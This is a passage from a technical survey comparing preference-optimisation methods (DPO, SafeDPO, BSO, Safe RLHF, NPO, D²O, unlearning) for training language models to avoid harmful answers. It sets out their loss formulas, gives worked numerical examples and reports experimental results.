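Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers. A harmless explanation is half as likely as a refusal, and a harmful answer is one hundredth as likely as the refusal. Because the probabilities must add up to 100%, the refusal has a probability of 66.2%, the explanation 33.1% and the harmful answer 0.7%. These ratios are enough to determine the harmful answer's probability, so training doesn't have to set it separately.

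By the same reasoning, penalising harmful answers and rewarding safe ones lead to the same optimal policy. If one scheme subtracts C from the reward of every harmful answer and another adds C to the reward of every safe answer, every answer's reward is C higher under the second scheme.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, prove a strong version of the claim. They assume that the true reward r is known and train the policy to match its differences:

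loss = {[r(y₁) − r(y₂)] − [r̂(y₁) − r̂(y₂)]}², averaged over pairs

Here r̂ is the policy's implicit reward, as in DPO. No term in the loss depends on a single answer alone, yet a policy that minimises the loss also maximises the full RLHF objective for any positive β. The proof requires a reference model that gives every answer nonzero probability, and training data that cover every prompt and every pair of answers.

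The argument depends on the size of each ratio, which can't be determined from a ranking alone. A model that gives a safe answer 51% of the time and a harmful one 49% of the time still ranks them correctly. DPO can learn the size of the ratios because people disagree, and the average loss is lowest when the margin predicts the actual share of people who prefer each answer.

### Stopping once the order is right

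An early ranking method asked only for the order. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, collected several answers to each prompt and had a reward model score them. The policy's own score for an answer, p, is the answer's average log-probability per token, with no reference model. The loss has two parts:

ranking loss = sum of max(0, p_worse − p_better) over all pairs

total loss = ranking loss − log π(y_best | x)

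If the better answer has an average log-probability of −1.2 per token and the worse one −1.0, the pair adds 0.2 to the loss. Once the better answer's average matches the worse one's, the pair adds nothing and no longer affects training. DPO would keep training on the pair, with a steadily weaker effect. The second part of the loss trains the model to imitate the highest-ranked answer in the list. Earlier work on summarisation had required larger gaps between answers further apart in the ranking. Yuan and colleagues left those gaps out because results were good without them and tuning their size took time.

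Training Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter instruction-following model, with RRHF on the HH-RLHF dataset raised its average reward score from −1.18 to −1.03. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, reached the same score. Human judges also found the two methods about equal, with 27 wins, 48 ties and 25 losses for RRHF. Imitation alone reached −1.14, so the ranking loss accounted for roughly three quarters of the improvement. In preliminary tests, giving the ranking loss 10 or 100 times as much weight made results worse.

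These scores mix helpfulness with harmlessness, and Yuan and colleagues did not count harmful answers. The imitation term also anchors the model, so the experiment doesn't show that ranking alone works. If every answer in a list is harmful, the model imitates the highest-ranked one.

Ranking answers by their average log-probability per token can also put a refusal above a harmful answer that the model is more likely to write, because the model samples answers according to their total probability. For example, a 50-token refusal averaging −1 per token ranks above a 20-token harmful answer averaging −1.5, so the ranking loss for this pair is already zero. But the totals are −50 and −30, so the model is nearly 500 million times as likely to write that exact harmful answer as that exact refusal.

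### Swapping and dropping pairs

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, set a stricter goal. They want the most helpful policy that stays near the reference model and never gives an unsafe answer. In the mathematics, every unsafe answer gets a reward of minus infinity, which turns the optimal policy into

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x) if y is safe, and 0 if y is unsafe

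where r measures helpfulness and Z(x) sums over safe answers only. To train towards this policy, they start with helpfulness comparisons in which each answer also has a safe or unsafe label. They then edit the data:

1. If the preferred answer is safe, they keep the pair.
2. If the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, they swap the two.
3. If both answers are unsafe, they drop the pair.

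For the prompt about bribing an official, if annotators judge the advice about using an intermediary more helpful than the suggestion to see an attorney, the second rule reverses their ranking. The two answers that explain how to hack a government database fall under the third rule.

The policy then trains on the edited pairs with the same loss as DPO with an offset. Here the offset is a fixed gap Δ when one answer is safe and the other unsafe, and zero when both are safe. It does not depend on how much better one answer is than the other.

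SafeDPO still uses a ranking loss, but it also needs an absolute judgement of each answer, because comparisons alone can't determine which pairs to swap or drop. It therefore supports the claim that a relative loss can be enough, but suggests that relative data alone are not. Safe RLHF, an earlier method, uses similar labels to train a separate cost model, which SafeDPO doesn't use.

The proof assumes that, for every prompt, the reference model's safe answers have a total probability of at least some fixed δ. Kim and colleagues consider this a mild assumption, since a model can always refuse. They also work out how large a finite penalty C must be to keep the total probability of unsafe answers below ε:

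C ≥ (r_max − r_min) + β log[(1 − δ) / δ] + β log[(1 − ε) / ε]

The first term is the range of helpfulness rewards. If that range is 1, β is 0.1, and safe answers make up only 5% of the reference model's output, a penalty of 2 is enough to keep unsafe answers below 0.1%. This is the same odds bound as for wide margins, with the penalty supplying the margin.

Kim and colleagues prove that Δ doesn't change which policies are optimal, because those policies already give unsafe answers zero probability. But Δ does change training. With Δ = 10, the value in their main tests, the weight on a safe-unsafe pair starts at 0.99995 and falls to 0.5 only when the margin reaches 10. They note that a large Δ makes each step resemble unlikelihood training. In practice, a ranking loss with a large enough Δ behaves much like a loss with a separate penalty.

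### What SafeDPO achieved

The main experiments used a seven-billion-parameter Alpaca model and about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. The table shows automatic scores for Δ = 10 on test prompts. On the helpfulness scale, 0 is the score of the fine-tuned starting model, and 10 is the score of a model trained with DPO on helpfulness comparisons without the gap.

| Training pairs | Harmless answers | Helpfulness |
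|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 51.6% | 9.18 |
| Helpfulness comparisons, minus pairs with an unsafe preferred answer | 62.1% | 8.82 |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 93.9% | 3.43 |
| SafeDPO | 97.2% | 4.86 |

The second row and SafeDPO differ only in the swapped pairs, which the filter discards and SafeDPO reverses. Including them raised the harmless share by 35 percentage points. Each of these pairs compares a safe answer with an unsafe one that was originally preferred, and training on them seems to improve safety far more than using a cleaner set of preferred answers does.

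The method trained on harmlessness data keeps pairs of two unsafe answers and ranks safe answers by how harmless they are. With the gap Δ added, it still came within about three points of SafeDPO's harmless share, up from 76.8% without the gap. Kim and colleagues call the improvements from adding Δ to other methods modest, but a rise of 17 points suggests that the gap can produce much of the improvement in harmlessness. SafeDPO's own harmless share was high at every Δ from 0 to 20, but its helpfulness suffered at 50.

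Other judges broadly agreed. GPT-4 rated all of SafeDPO's answers harmless. Five human annotators, judging two answers to each of 100 questions, rated 94.3% of SafeDPO's answers safe, compared with 93.2% for Safe RLHF and 43% for the starting model. With 200 answers, the difference between SafeDPO and Safe RLHF is too small to show which is safer. With other base models, from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, the automatic scorer rated between 95.5% and 97.9% of answers harmless. But SafeDPO declined more harmless requests than competing methods did.

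### The ratio behind the gap

In SafeDPO, Δ is an addition that the goal doesn't require. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, derive the same gap from the goal. BSO stands for Bregman Safety Optimization. They subtract a finite penalty C from the helpfulness reward of every unsafe answer, and the optimal policy then satisfies

π*(y_w | x) / π*(y_l | x) = [π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] × [P(y_w beats y_l) / P(y_l beats y_w)]^(1/β) × exp(−C(s_w − s_l) / β)

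The first factor comes from the reference model, the second from people's helpfulness preferences, and the third from the safety labels, where s is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one.

Suppose the reference model writes a harmful answer nine times as often as a safe one, and 80% of people find the harmful answer more helpful. With β = 0.1 and no penalty, the harmful answer is about 9.4 million times as likely as the safe one under the optimal policy. A penalty of 1 cuts this ratio to about 430. With a penalty of 2, the safe answer is about 51 times as likely as the harmful one.

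Training compares the ratio of preferences in the data with a corresponding ratio computed from the policy. To measure the mismatch, Nguyen and colleagues use Bregman divergences, each of which is the gap between a convex curve and its tangent line. Such a gap is zero only when the two ratios are equal. Every suitable curve gives a different loss, and all the losses have the same optimal policy. One choice of curve gives the logistic loss

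−log σ(r̂(y_w) − r̂(y_l) + C(s_w − s_l))

which is SafeDPO's loss with C in place of Δ.

The formula also shows why SafeDPO drops pairs in which both answers are unsafe. The penalty cancels out of the ratio of their probabilities, so the formula still ranks one above the other. But with a large penalty, the optimal policy gives both a probability near zero, and their order makes no practical difference. Training on such a pair could even do harm by raising the probability of the milder answer, which hard preference sampling was meant to avoid.

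Dropping pairs has a drawback that the formula doesn't show. If all the answers collected for a prompt are unsafe, the model learns nothing from that prompt, and nothing lowers the probability of those answers. The model has to learn how to handle the prompt from other prompts, even though prompts that draw only unsafe answers are among those where it most needs training.

Nguyen and colleagues also swap and drop pairs, because a large C makes training numerically unstable. Their proof covers the loss on the original comparisons, but they train on the modified ones. In the training loss, swapping already takes the place of a very large penalty, so C adds a further gap.

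### How BSO performed

For the experiments, Nguyen and colleagues chose a curve that gives safe-unsafe pairs much more weight than DPO does. DPO's weight can't exceed 1. Theirs is

weight = (R^(1+λ) + R^(−λ)) / 4, where R = exp(C − margin) for a safe-unsafe pair

and λ sets how fast the weight grows. For pairs with the same safety label, C drops out of R, so the weight starts at 0.5, as in DPO. With their preferred settings of C = 30 and λ = 0.2, a safe-unsafe pair starts with a weight of about 10¹⁵. They cap the size of each training step, but pairs that cross the safety line must still dominate any batch that contains them, at least early in training.

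BSO gave the best combination of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods tested, which included SafeDPO and Safe RLHF, on two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-3B, trained on the same PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. Its advantage was clearer on the smaller model. When DeepSeek-V4 judged the Llama answers, BSO again came first on both measures.

BSO was also tested on the Qwen model with eight values of the penalty C, from 5 to 50. Small penalties barely made the answers safer. The best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness came at C = 30, where BSO was slightly more harmless than SafeDPO. From 40 upwards, helpfulness fell without any gain in harmlessness. The optimal policy can't explain this pattern, because under that policy a larger penalty always makes unsafe answers rarer. The problem must lie in training, as it probably did when SafeDPO's Δ reached 50.

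Changing λ gave a similar result. The best value was 0.2, and at 0.6 and above both helpfulness and harmlessness collapsed. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that pairs with the same safety label help stabilise training. Both sweeps used only the half-billion-parameter model, so the best settings for larger models may differ.

### Answers outside the data

The proofs by Nguyen and colleagues and by Fisch and colleagues both assume that the data cover every answer. Real datasets contain a handful of answers per prompt, and the ratios between their probabilities do not constrain how much probability all the other answers have.

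Consider a prompt with three possible answers, of which only the first two appear in the data. The safe answer is preferred, one harmful answer is dispreferred, and a second harmful answer is missing. The reference model gives the first two equal probability. Two very different policies then have exactly the same DPO loss:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answer | 99% | 1% |
| Harmful answer in the data | almost 0 | almost 0 |
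| Harmful answer not in the data | 1% | 99% |
| Reward margin (β = 0.1) | 4 | 4 |

In both cases, the harmful answer in the data is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ times as likely as the safe one. The ranking is perfect, and the loss is no lower for Policy A.

Fisch and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. They study a case where each answer appears in only one pair and the model can set each answer's probability freely. The DPO loss then keeps falling as the dispreferred answers' probabilities approach zero, as long as the preferred answers keep some probability, however small. Nearly all the remaining probability can move to answers that appear in no pair. A larger β slows the approach to such a policy but doesn't change the endpoint.

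SafeDPO's changes to DPO don't remove the problem and may make it worse. When annotators disagree, ordinary DPO's loss is lowest at a finite margin. SafeDPO treats a safe answer as certain to beat an unsafe one, so widening the margin always lowers its loss further. That is the intended result for the harmful answer in the pair, but for harmful answers outside the data, the guarantee depends on coverage that the data lack.

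The case that Fisch and colleagues study is extreme, because real language models can't set each answer's probability freely. Training on one refusal also changes the probability of similar refusals, and a model that learns to avoid one recipe for a poison may learn to avoid others. SafeDPO's results on new prompts suggest that models often generalise in this way. Fisch and colleagues reply that overfitting is a realistic danger, because models have billions of parameters and datasets usually have only one or a few judgements per pair. In their summarisation experiments, however, DPO did about as well as their alternatives when the data were unbiased, and fell behind only when the data had a misleading link between a summary's length and its quality.

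One proposed remedy trains the policy to match the finite reward differences of a separate reward model. This loss is still purely relative, but it stops the margins from growing without limit. Another remedy adds KL(π_ref ‖ π), a penalty that grows when the policy gives very little probability to answers that the reference model often produces. This penalty depends on the answers' probabilities themselves, so it goes beyond ranking.

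### Preferences that no scores can fit

Even complete preference data may not fit any single set of scores. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses what DPO learns in that case. If 73% of people prefer answer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, each pair has a margin of 1. The margin between A and C must then be 2, which means 88% should prefer A to C. If only 73% do, no scores fit all three results, even though the ranking A, B, C is consistent with each of them.

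Wills and colleagues add up the log-odds of preference around each such triangle of answers and average the square of the sum. The result is zero exactly when Bradley-Terry scores exist. Otherwise, a larger model can't remove the error. In the example, the least-squares scores put A and B 0.67 apart instead of 1. At β = 0.1, that changes the optimal ratio between the two answers by a factor of 28.

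This weakens the claim that comparisons determine the right probabilities, but it threatens safety less than missing answers do. After SafeDPO's swaps, every safe answer beats every unsafe one, so no cycle of preferences can include both kinds. Inconsistent preferences among safe answers can still distort their ranking by quality.

### Whether training produces the ranking

All of this assumes that training gets the ranking right. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tested how often models give the preferred answer in a pair a higher probability than the other one. Most of the well-known models they tested scored below 60% on common preference datasets. On one set of validation pairs, four tuned models, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO, scored 53% to 54% by average probability per token and 40% to 42% by total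 probability. Perfect training would typically have given 73% to 98% on the first measure and 93% to 99% on the second.

They then trained three models on HH-RLHF with DPO and tracked individual pairs. When held-out loss was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked in the wrong order. The margins had grown, mostly on pairs already in the right order.

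The reward margin DPO needs to correct the order of two answers depends on the reference model. Let c be the log of the dispreferred answer's probability divided by the preferred answer's, both under the reference model. DPO corrects the order only once the margin reaches βc. At β = 0.1, a pair with c = 10 needs a margin of 1, so its loss has to fall from 0.69 to 0.31. A pair with c = 100 needs a margin of 10 and a loss below 0.00005. DPO gives this pair very little weight long before then, so training almost stops increasing its margin. For long answers, c can be in the hundreds.

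Low ranking accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that a model behaves badly. The preferred answer is often longer, which lowers its total probability regardless of its quality. A model can also refuse in thousands of wordings, each less likely than one short harmful answer, and still refuse most of the time. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. In their tests, ranking accuracy and win rate (how often a judge preferred the model's answers) rose together while the model was close to the reference model. Further away, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell.

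DPO does better on an easier test, which measures only whether training raised the preferred answer's probability relative to the other answer's. RewardBench applies this test to DPO models, so their safety scores there don't show how often the safe answer was more likely. Wills and colleagues prove that a low loss guarantees success on the easier test. If the loss is within 0.005 of its lowest possible value, accuracy is within 10 percentage points of the best possible. They add that passing this test doesn't rule out likelihood displacement.

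Ranking accuracies from other years are hard to compare with those from 2024. RRHF raised accuracy from 45% to 61.75% in 2023, but its loss works directly on average probability per token. In *AgenticGen* (2026), DPO raised average accuracy from 50.2% to 57.4% in a system that plans and drafts advertising videos, a task unrelated to harm. The 50.2% is based on the model's own probabilities and the 57.4% on implicit rewards, so the change of measure may account for part of the gain. *AMaPO* (2025) still uses ranking accuracy as its main tool for studying training, but notes that this accuracy predicts performance only within a certain distance from the reference model.

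Developers continue to use relative losses despite these findings. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open language models, describes one pass of DPO over 150,000 to 260,000 pairs, with each answer's log-probability ratio divided by the answer's length. Performance improved up to a point that varied by task and then worsened with further tuning, so the developers searched for the best learning rate and number of pairs.

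## The case for rejecting harmful answers in their own right

SafeDPO and BSO train with ranking losses, but both need labels that mark each answer as safe or unsafe. Supporters of rejection think training should use these labels more directly, because a comparison shows only which of two answers is better, not whether the better one is acceptable.

Developers can add an absolute judgement of harm by using a separate model to score each answer against a fixed threshold, or by applying a loss to each harmful answer on its own.

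### Two harmful answers

Suppose a user asks how to poison a neighbour's dog. The reference model refuses 80% of the time, names a poison 10% of the time, and both names a poison and explains how to avoid suspicion the remaining 10%. Of the two harmful answers, annotators prefer the one that only names a poison, and DPO trains on that pair.

With β = 0.1, a margin of 0.5 makes the milder answer about 148 times as likely as the worse one. The policy can reach this ratio by moving nearly all of the worse answer's probability to the milder one, which then makes up 19.9% of the output, while the total share of harmful answers stays at 20%. It can also refuse more, until the milder answer makes up 1.99% of the output and the worse one 0.01%. The DPO loss is the same in both cases, although the second policy produces harmful answers a tenth as often.

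Nguyen and colleagues avoid this problem by using safety labels to drop such pairs.

Experts' comparisons can also be a poor guide to what is acceptable. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons of medical answers by more than 700 clinicians. The clinicians also scored the answers from −2 to 2, using negative scores for misleading or unsafe content. GPT-OSS-120B was the most preferred of the twelve models in the published results, yet 18.0% of its harmlessness scores were negative, the highest share. DeepSeek-Chat, the third most preferred, had the lowest share, at 5.0%. The models didn't all answer the same questions, so these figures don't show which model is safest. But surface features such as length and clarity explained slightly more of the clinicians' choices than their scores for accuracy and harmlessness.

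### A score with a meaningful zero

The best-known threshold method comes from Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*. Crowdworkers first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe only if it raised no concern in any of them. They then compared pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A reward model learned from the helpfulness comparisons, and a cost model learned from the harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels together. The cost model's loss for a pair is

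cost loss = −log σ(c(y_m) − c(y_n)) − log σ(s_m × c(y_m)) − log σ(s_n × c(y_n))

Here c is the cost, y_m is the more harmful answer and y_n is the less harmful one. The label s is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry ranking loss. The other two terms push the cost above zero for harmful answers and below zero for harmless ones.

If the cost model gives the worse of the two poison answers a cost of 1 and the milder one −1, the ranking term is already small, at 0.13. The label terms add 0.31 for the worse answer and 1.31 for the milder one, which has a negative cost even though both answers are labelled harmful. Adding 3 to both costs leaves the ranking term unchanged and cuts the label terms to 0.02 and 0.13.

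Dai and colleagues interpret the label terms as comparisons with an imaginary answer that lies exactly on the border between safe and harmful and always has a cost of zero. On this reading, an absolute judgement is also a comparison, but always with the same reference answer. The disagreement with defenders of ranking is then partly about data, since ordinary preference pairs don't include that answer.

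The labels were also easier to predict than the rankings. In the first round of training, the cost model correctly classified 95.6% of test answers as safe or unsafe, but picked the more harmful of two answers only 74.5% of the time. In the next two rounds, its accuracy on the labels was about 85%, still well above its accuracy on rankings.

### How the threshold enters training

Ideally, the policy would earn the highest possible reward while giving only answers with a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce a condition on every possible answer, so Dai and colleagues limit the average instead:

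maximise the average of r(x, y), subject to: average of c(x, y) + d ≤ 0

The constant d sets how strict the limit is. Ji and colleagues enforce it with a Lagrange multiplier, λ ≥ 0, which sets how heavily harm is penalized. Training alternates between using PPO to raise the policy's average score on r − λc and adjusting λ, which rises if the average cost is over the limit and falls if it is under. In practice, they also divide the combined training loss by 1 + λ to keep its scale from growing with λ.

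Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, add the usual KL penalty and derive the best policy for a given λ:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp([r(x, y) − λc(x, y)] / β) / Z(x)

If λ is fixed, this policy depends only on differences in cost, just as it depends only on differences in reward. The zero point of the cost matters because it determines when λ stops rising.

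For example, suppose the reference model is equally likely to give a refusal and a harmful answer. The refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −2, and the harmful answer has a reward of 1 and a cost of 2. With β = 0.1 and λ = 0, the optimal policy gives the harmful answer more than 99.99% of the time, so the average cost is close to 2 and λ rises. At λ = 0.25, the two answers are equally likely and the average cost is zero, which satisfies a limit with d = 0 even though half of the answers are harmful. With d = 1.9, λ has to reach about 0.34, and the harmful share falls to 2.5%.

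A limit on average cost can allow many harmful answers, because very safe ones offset them. In an experiment by Liu, Zheng and Sun, one policy met a limit of zero with an average cost of −0.58, but the spread was ±16.70, so a large share of its answers probably had positive costs. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods that tighten the limit. HC-RLHF requires a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

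### What Safe RLHF achieved

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca with three rounds of Safe RLHF. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the starting model's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Human judges also found the final model more helpful. Before the second and third rounds, the researchers searched for prompts that still drew harmful answers and added them to the training data, so the improvement is not due to the cost model alone.

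To test Safe RLHF against ordinary RLHF, the researchers had crowdworkers compare the first-round answers on overall quality only, then ran ordinary RLHF on the results. Helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. Crowdworkers also agreed with each other less often when giving a single overall verdict (61.7%) than when judging helpfulness (69.0%) and safety (66.5%) separately.

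The threshold alone was not enough, however. When the researchers replaced the cost model with a classifier that only labeled answers safe or unsafe, harmlessness again improved much less. The ranking term seems to guide training by distinguishing degrees of harm on each side of the threshold.

The Safe RLHF paper also tested fixing the weight of the harm penalty before training, at seven values from 0.01 to 100. Low weights left the model too harmful, high ones made it less helpful, and none matched Safe RLHF, which adjusts the weight, λ, during training. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the final λ should lead to the same optimal policy, so the benefit of the threshold may be mainly that training finds a suitable weight automatically.

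Once a cost model exists, a ranking loss can do the rest. Liu, Zheng and Sun choose a λ, compute r − λc for both answers in each pair, use these scores to generate new preferences, and train on them with DPO. They tested this on Llama-2-7B:

| Training | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of example answers | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| DPO on helpfulness | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| DPO on r − 0.4c | 4.26 | −0.58 |
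| DPO on r − c | 2.90 | −9.47 |

DPO on helpfulness made answers more harmful on average than imitation did. When costs, which measure harm, were included, the same loss brought the average cost below zero and still gave higher reward than imitation. As in SafeDPO, the absolute judgement of harm comes from the data, while the policy's loss only compares answers.

### A loss on the harmful answer alone

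Negative preference optimization (NPO) needs neither a cost model nor a preferred answer. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, developed it for unlearning, which aims to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. The loss is

NPO loss = −(2 / β) × log σ(−r̂(y)), averaged over the unwanted answers

where r̂ is the implicit reward from DPO. Removing the preferred answer's reward from the DPO loss leaves −log σ(−r̂(y_l)), which is the same expression apart from the constant 2 / β. In effect, NPO compares each unwanted answer with an imaginary one whose implicit reward is always zero, much like the borderline answer in the cost model. Applied to the two answers about poison, it pushes both of them down.

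The older approach, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse. It uses log π(y | x) itself as the loss, so each step makes the unwanted answer less likely. The two gradients differ only in a weight:

gradient ascent: ∇ log π(y | x)

NPO: 2σ(r̂(y)) × ∇ log π(y | x)

NPO's weight is 1 at the start of training, 0.24 when the implicit reward has fallen to −2, and 0.04 at −4. At β = 0.1, a reward of −2 means that the answer is about half a billion times less likely than at the start. In gradient ascent, the weight stays at 1 throughout training. Since log π(y | x) has no lower limit, gradient ascent can keep reducing the loss long after the model has almost stopped giving the answer, and each step still changes the model's parameters by a similar amount. The model uses the same parameters for all its other answers, so those get worse too.

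Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove that, in a simple logistic model, gradient ascent moves the parameters away from their starting values in proportion to the number of steps, while under negative preference optimization (NPO) the distance grows only with the logarithm of that number. A smaller β delays the shrinking of NPO's updates, and as β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

NPO's weight also differs from DPO's in a way that matters for harm. Suppose training has raised a safe answer's implicit reward to 6 and a harmful answer's to 2, so both have become more likely. DPO's weight depends on the gap between the two rewards, which is 4, so the pair gets less than 2% of the maximum weight. NPO's weight depends only on the harmful answer's reward, so it is 88% of its maximum.

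The researchers tested NPO on a benchmark of 200 invented authors. Llama-2-7B-chat had to forget facts about some of them and remember the rest. Gradient ascent quickly destroyed the model's general abilities and left it writing gibberish. When the model had to forget 10% of the authors, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the facts to be remembered made it forget meaningfully while keeping most of its abilities. However, forgetting a fictional biography is easier to define than avoiding harm, and the researchers left adversarial prompts to future work.

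### Learning from bad answers

A model may also learn more from the bad answers in safety data than from the good ones. In *Negating Negatives*, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) argue that people identify harmful answers more reliably than good ones, and that DPO reinforces the harmful answers that datasets mark as preferred.

Their method, Distributional Dispreference Optimization (D²O), discards the human-preferred answers. For each prompt, the model itself writes several answers, 11 in the main experiments, under instructions that include moral guidance. With the settings they used, the loss is

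−log σ(average r̂ of the model's own answers − r̂(y_l))

D²O compares y_l, an answer that people judged worse, with an average over several other answers, so an occasional harmful one among them does less damage. Its loss depends only on a difference between rewards, so it is still a ranking method, but the only human judgements it uses are about bad answers.

Duan and colleagues trained Alpaca on about 14,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. In the table, the Safe RLHF cost model scores the answers for harmfulness (lower is better), and the Safe RLHF reward model scores them for helpfulness (higher is better).

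| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1.36 | −11.86 |
| Gradient ascent on bad answers | 1.21 | −12.01 |
| Imitation of human-preferred answers | −0.35 | −12.18 |
| NPO-type loss on bad answers | −0.91 | −13.49 |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 |
| DPO, bad answers against the model's own | −2.97 | −11.88 |
| DPO on the full dataset | −3.16 | −13.28 |
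| D²O | −4.27 | −13.17 |

D²O produced the least harmful answers, even compared with DPO trained on about 23 times as many human labels. Two human annotators compared answers to 200 prompts from D²O, the starting model and the model trained with DPO on the full dataset, and they also rated D²O the most harmless. D²O was somewhat less helpful than the starting model.

The other rows give mixed support for rejecting harmful answers in their own right. Training on bad answers alone reduced harmfulness almost as much as DPO on the human-labelled pairs, so the human-preferred answers contributed little. But replacing them with the model's own answers helped a great deal, although some of that gain may come from having more answers to train on. When Duan and colleagues removed the special instructions for writing those answers, D²O's harmfulness score was 1.09, barely better than the starting model's.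 D²O therefore still needs good answers, although people don't have to write or select them.

### What replaces a rejected answer

Lowering an answer's probability doesn't determine which answers become more likely instead. In the tests with invented authors, NPO replaced the forgotten facts with fluent but false statements. Such statements are harmless in a fictional biography but could be dangerous in an answer about drug doses. One way to control the replacement is to also train the model to imitate refusals, as Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) do in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*.

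The evidence conflicts on whether lowering listed harmful answers also makes unlisted ones less likely.

The most encouraging results come from Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*. They trained two models using harmful answers to only 100 questions, along with refusals and ordinary conversations, and tested them on 100 different harmful questions wrapped in hand-written adversarial prompts. Using an NPO-type loss to lower the probability of the harmful answers cut the attack success rate from 67.8% to 0.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 74.2% to 1.7% for Mistral-7B. Training the models to imitate the refusals without lowering that probability reduced the rate only to 54.3% and 27.3%, respectively.

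They suggest that the effect spreads because harmful answers share features such as opening phrases and practical steps, and because the models have similar internal representations of them. A model that unlearns instructions for theft may therefore lose some of its ability to explain how to build a bomb. The defence was weaker against attacks that keep revising the prompt in response to the model's answers. These attacks still succeeded 15% of the time against Llama and 26% against Mistral. Many of the failures involved open-ended requests that don't depend on any particular piece of knowledge, such as a request for a post arguing that disabled people are an economic burden.

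DPO did just as well on the hand-written prompts when β was small, with success rates of 0.2% and 0.4%, compared with 24.1% and 7.7% when β was large. The small β also made harmful answers far less likely, including answers to questions outside the training data. These results favour greatly reducing the probability of harmful answers, which a ranking loss can also do with the right settings.

In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) found much weaker generalisation. They adapted four models of one to seven billion parameters to medicine or mathematics while trying to make them safe. One method applied gradient ascent to 40,000 harmful examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, and another applied DPO to 40,000 preference pairs. They tested each model on two sets of harmful questions, both in plain form and inside 20 kinds of adversarial prompt.

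For the medical models, unlearning the listed examples brought the attack success rate to 0% on both sets of plain questions, but the rate was still between 21% and 42% on the adversarial versions. DPO's rate on plain questions was slightly higher, at up to 2.8%, but DPO resisted the adversarial versions better. Sasaki and colleagues say that DPO typically reduced attack success to about 5–10%, though its results on adversarial prompts varied widely. The table shows the rates on the first adversarial set.

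| Model | Medicine: unlearning | Medicine: DPO | Mathematics: unlearning | Mathematics: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.0% | 6.7% | 0.6% | 16.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.5% | 3.5% | 10.7% | 8.7% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 22.5% | 20.8% | 0.0% | 19.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 42.1% | 28.6% | 42.0% | 28.5% |

DPO did better than unlearning for every medical model, though only slightly for the smaller OLMo. In mathematics, unlearning was almost perfect for the two smallest models and worse than DPO for the other two. Listed unlearning's success on plain questions did not reliably predict its success on adversarial ones, but the comparison doesn't show that it always fails under attack.

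To explain the failures, Sasaki and colleagues examined the models' internal states just before an answer began. In those states, plain harmful questions formed a separate group, and unlearning worked well on them. Adversarial wording moved the same questions closer to ordinary requests, where unlearning failed on some of them.

This test used gradient ascent, so it doesn't show how NPO would have done. The unlearning method also had no examples of refusals, whereas DPO's pairs included preferred answers. But missing refusals can't be the whole explanation. Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested two methods that disrupt a model's internal processing of harmful answers without teaching refusals. With the hand-written prompts, these methods cut attack success on new questions to between 0.5% and 14.6%.

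Sasaki and colleagues' own method avoids listing harmful answers altogether. They train the model towards random output on text it generates itself, while preserving its skills in one chosen field. When the output is close to random, the system shows a fixed refusal instead. Attack success on the adversarial prompts fell to 0.3% or less for all four models in both fields. But the models also lost many harmless abilities. The largest medical model's accuracy on a test of school mathematics, for example, fell from 71% to 0.4%. The protection was also easy to undo. Further training of a protected model on only 400 ordinary examples raised attack success to about 40%, which suggests that the method had suppressed the model's harmful abilities without erasing them.

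## The case for raising the safe answer in its own right

Supporters of a fourth position want the training loss to determine which answers replace the harmful ones. They usually add an anchoring term to the loss to maintain or raise the probability of the safe answer itself.

### What a ranking loss leaves open

Let a(y) = log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], the change in an answer's log-probability relative to the reference model. Now lower both changes in a pair by the same amount k:

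margin before = β × [a(y_w) − a(y_l)]

margin after = β × [(a(y_w) − k) − (a(y_l) − k)] = β × [a(y_w) − a(y_l)]

With k = 10, both answers are about 22,000 times less likely than before, but the margin and the DPO loss are the same. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the safe answer is likely, or even that it is more likely than under the reference model. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows that both probabilities fell in a small Pythia model trained on HH-RLHF while the gap between them grew.

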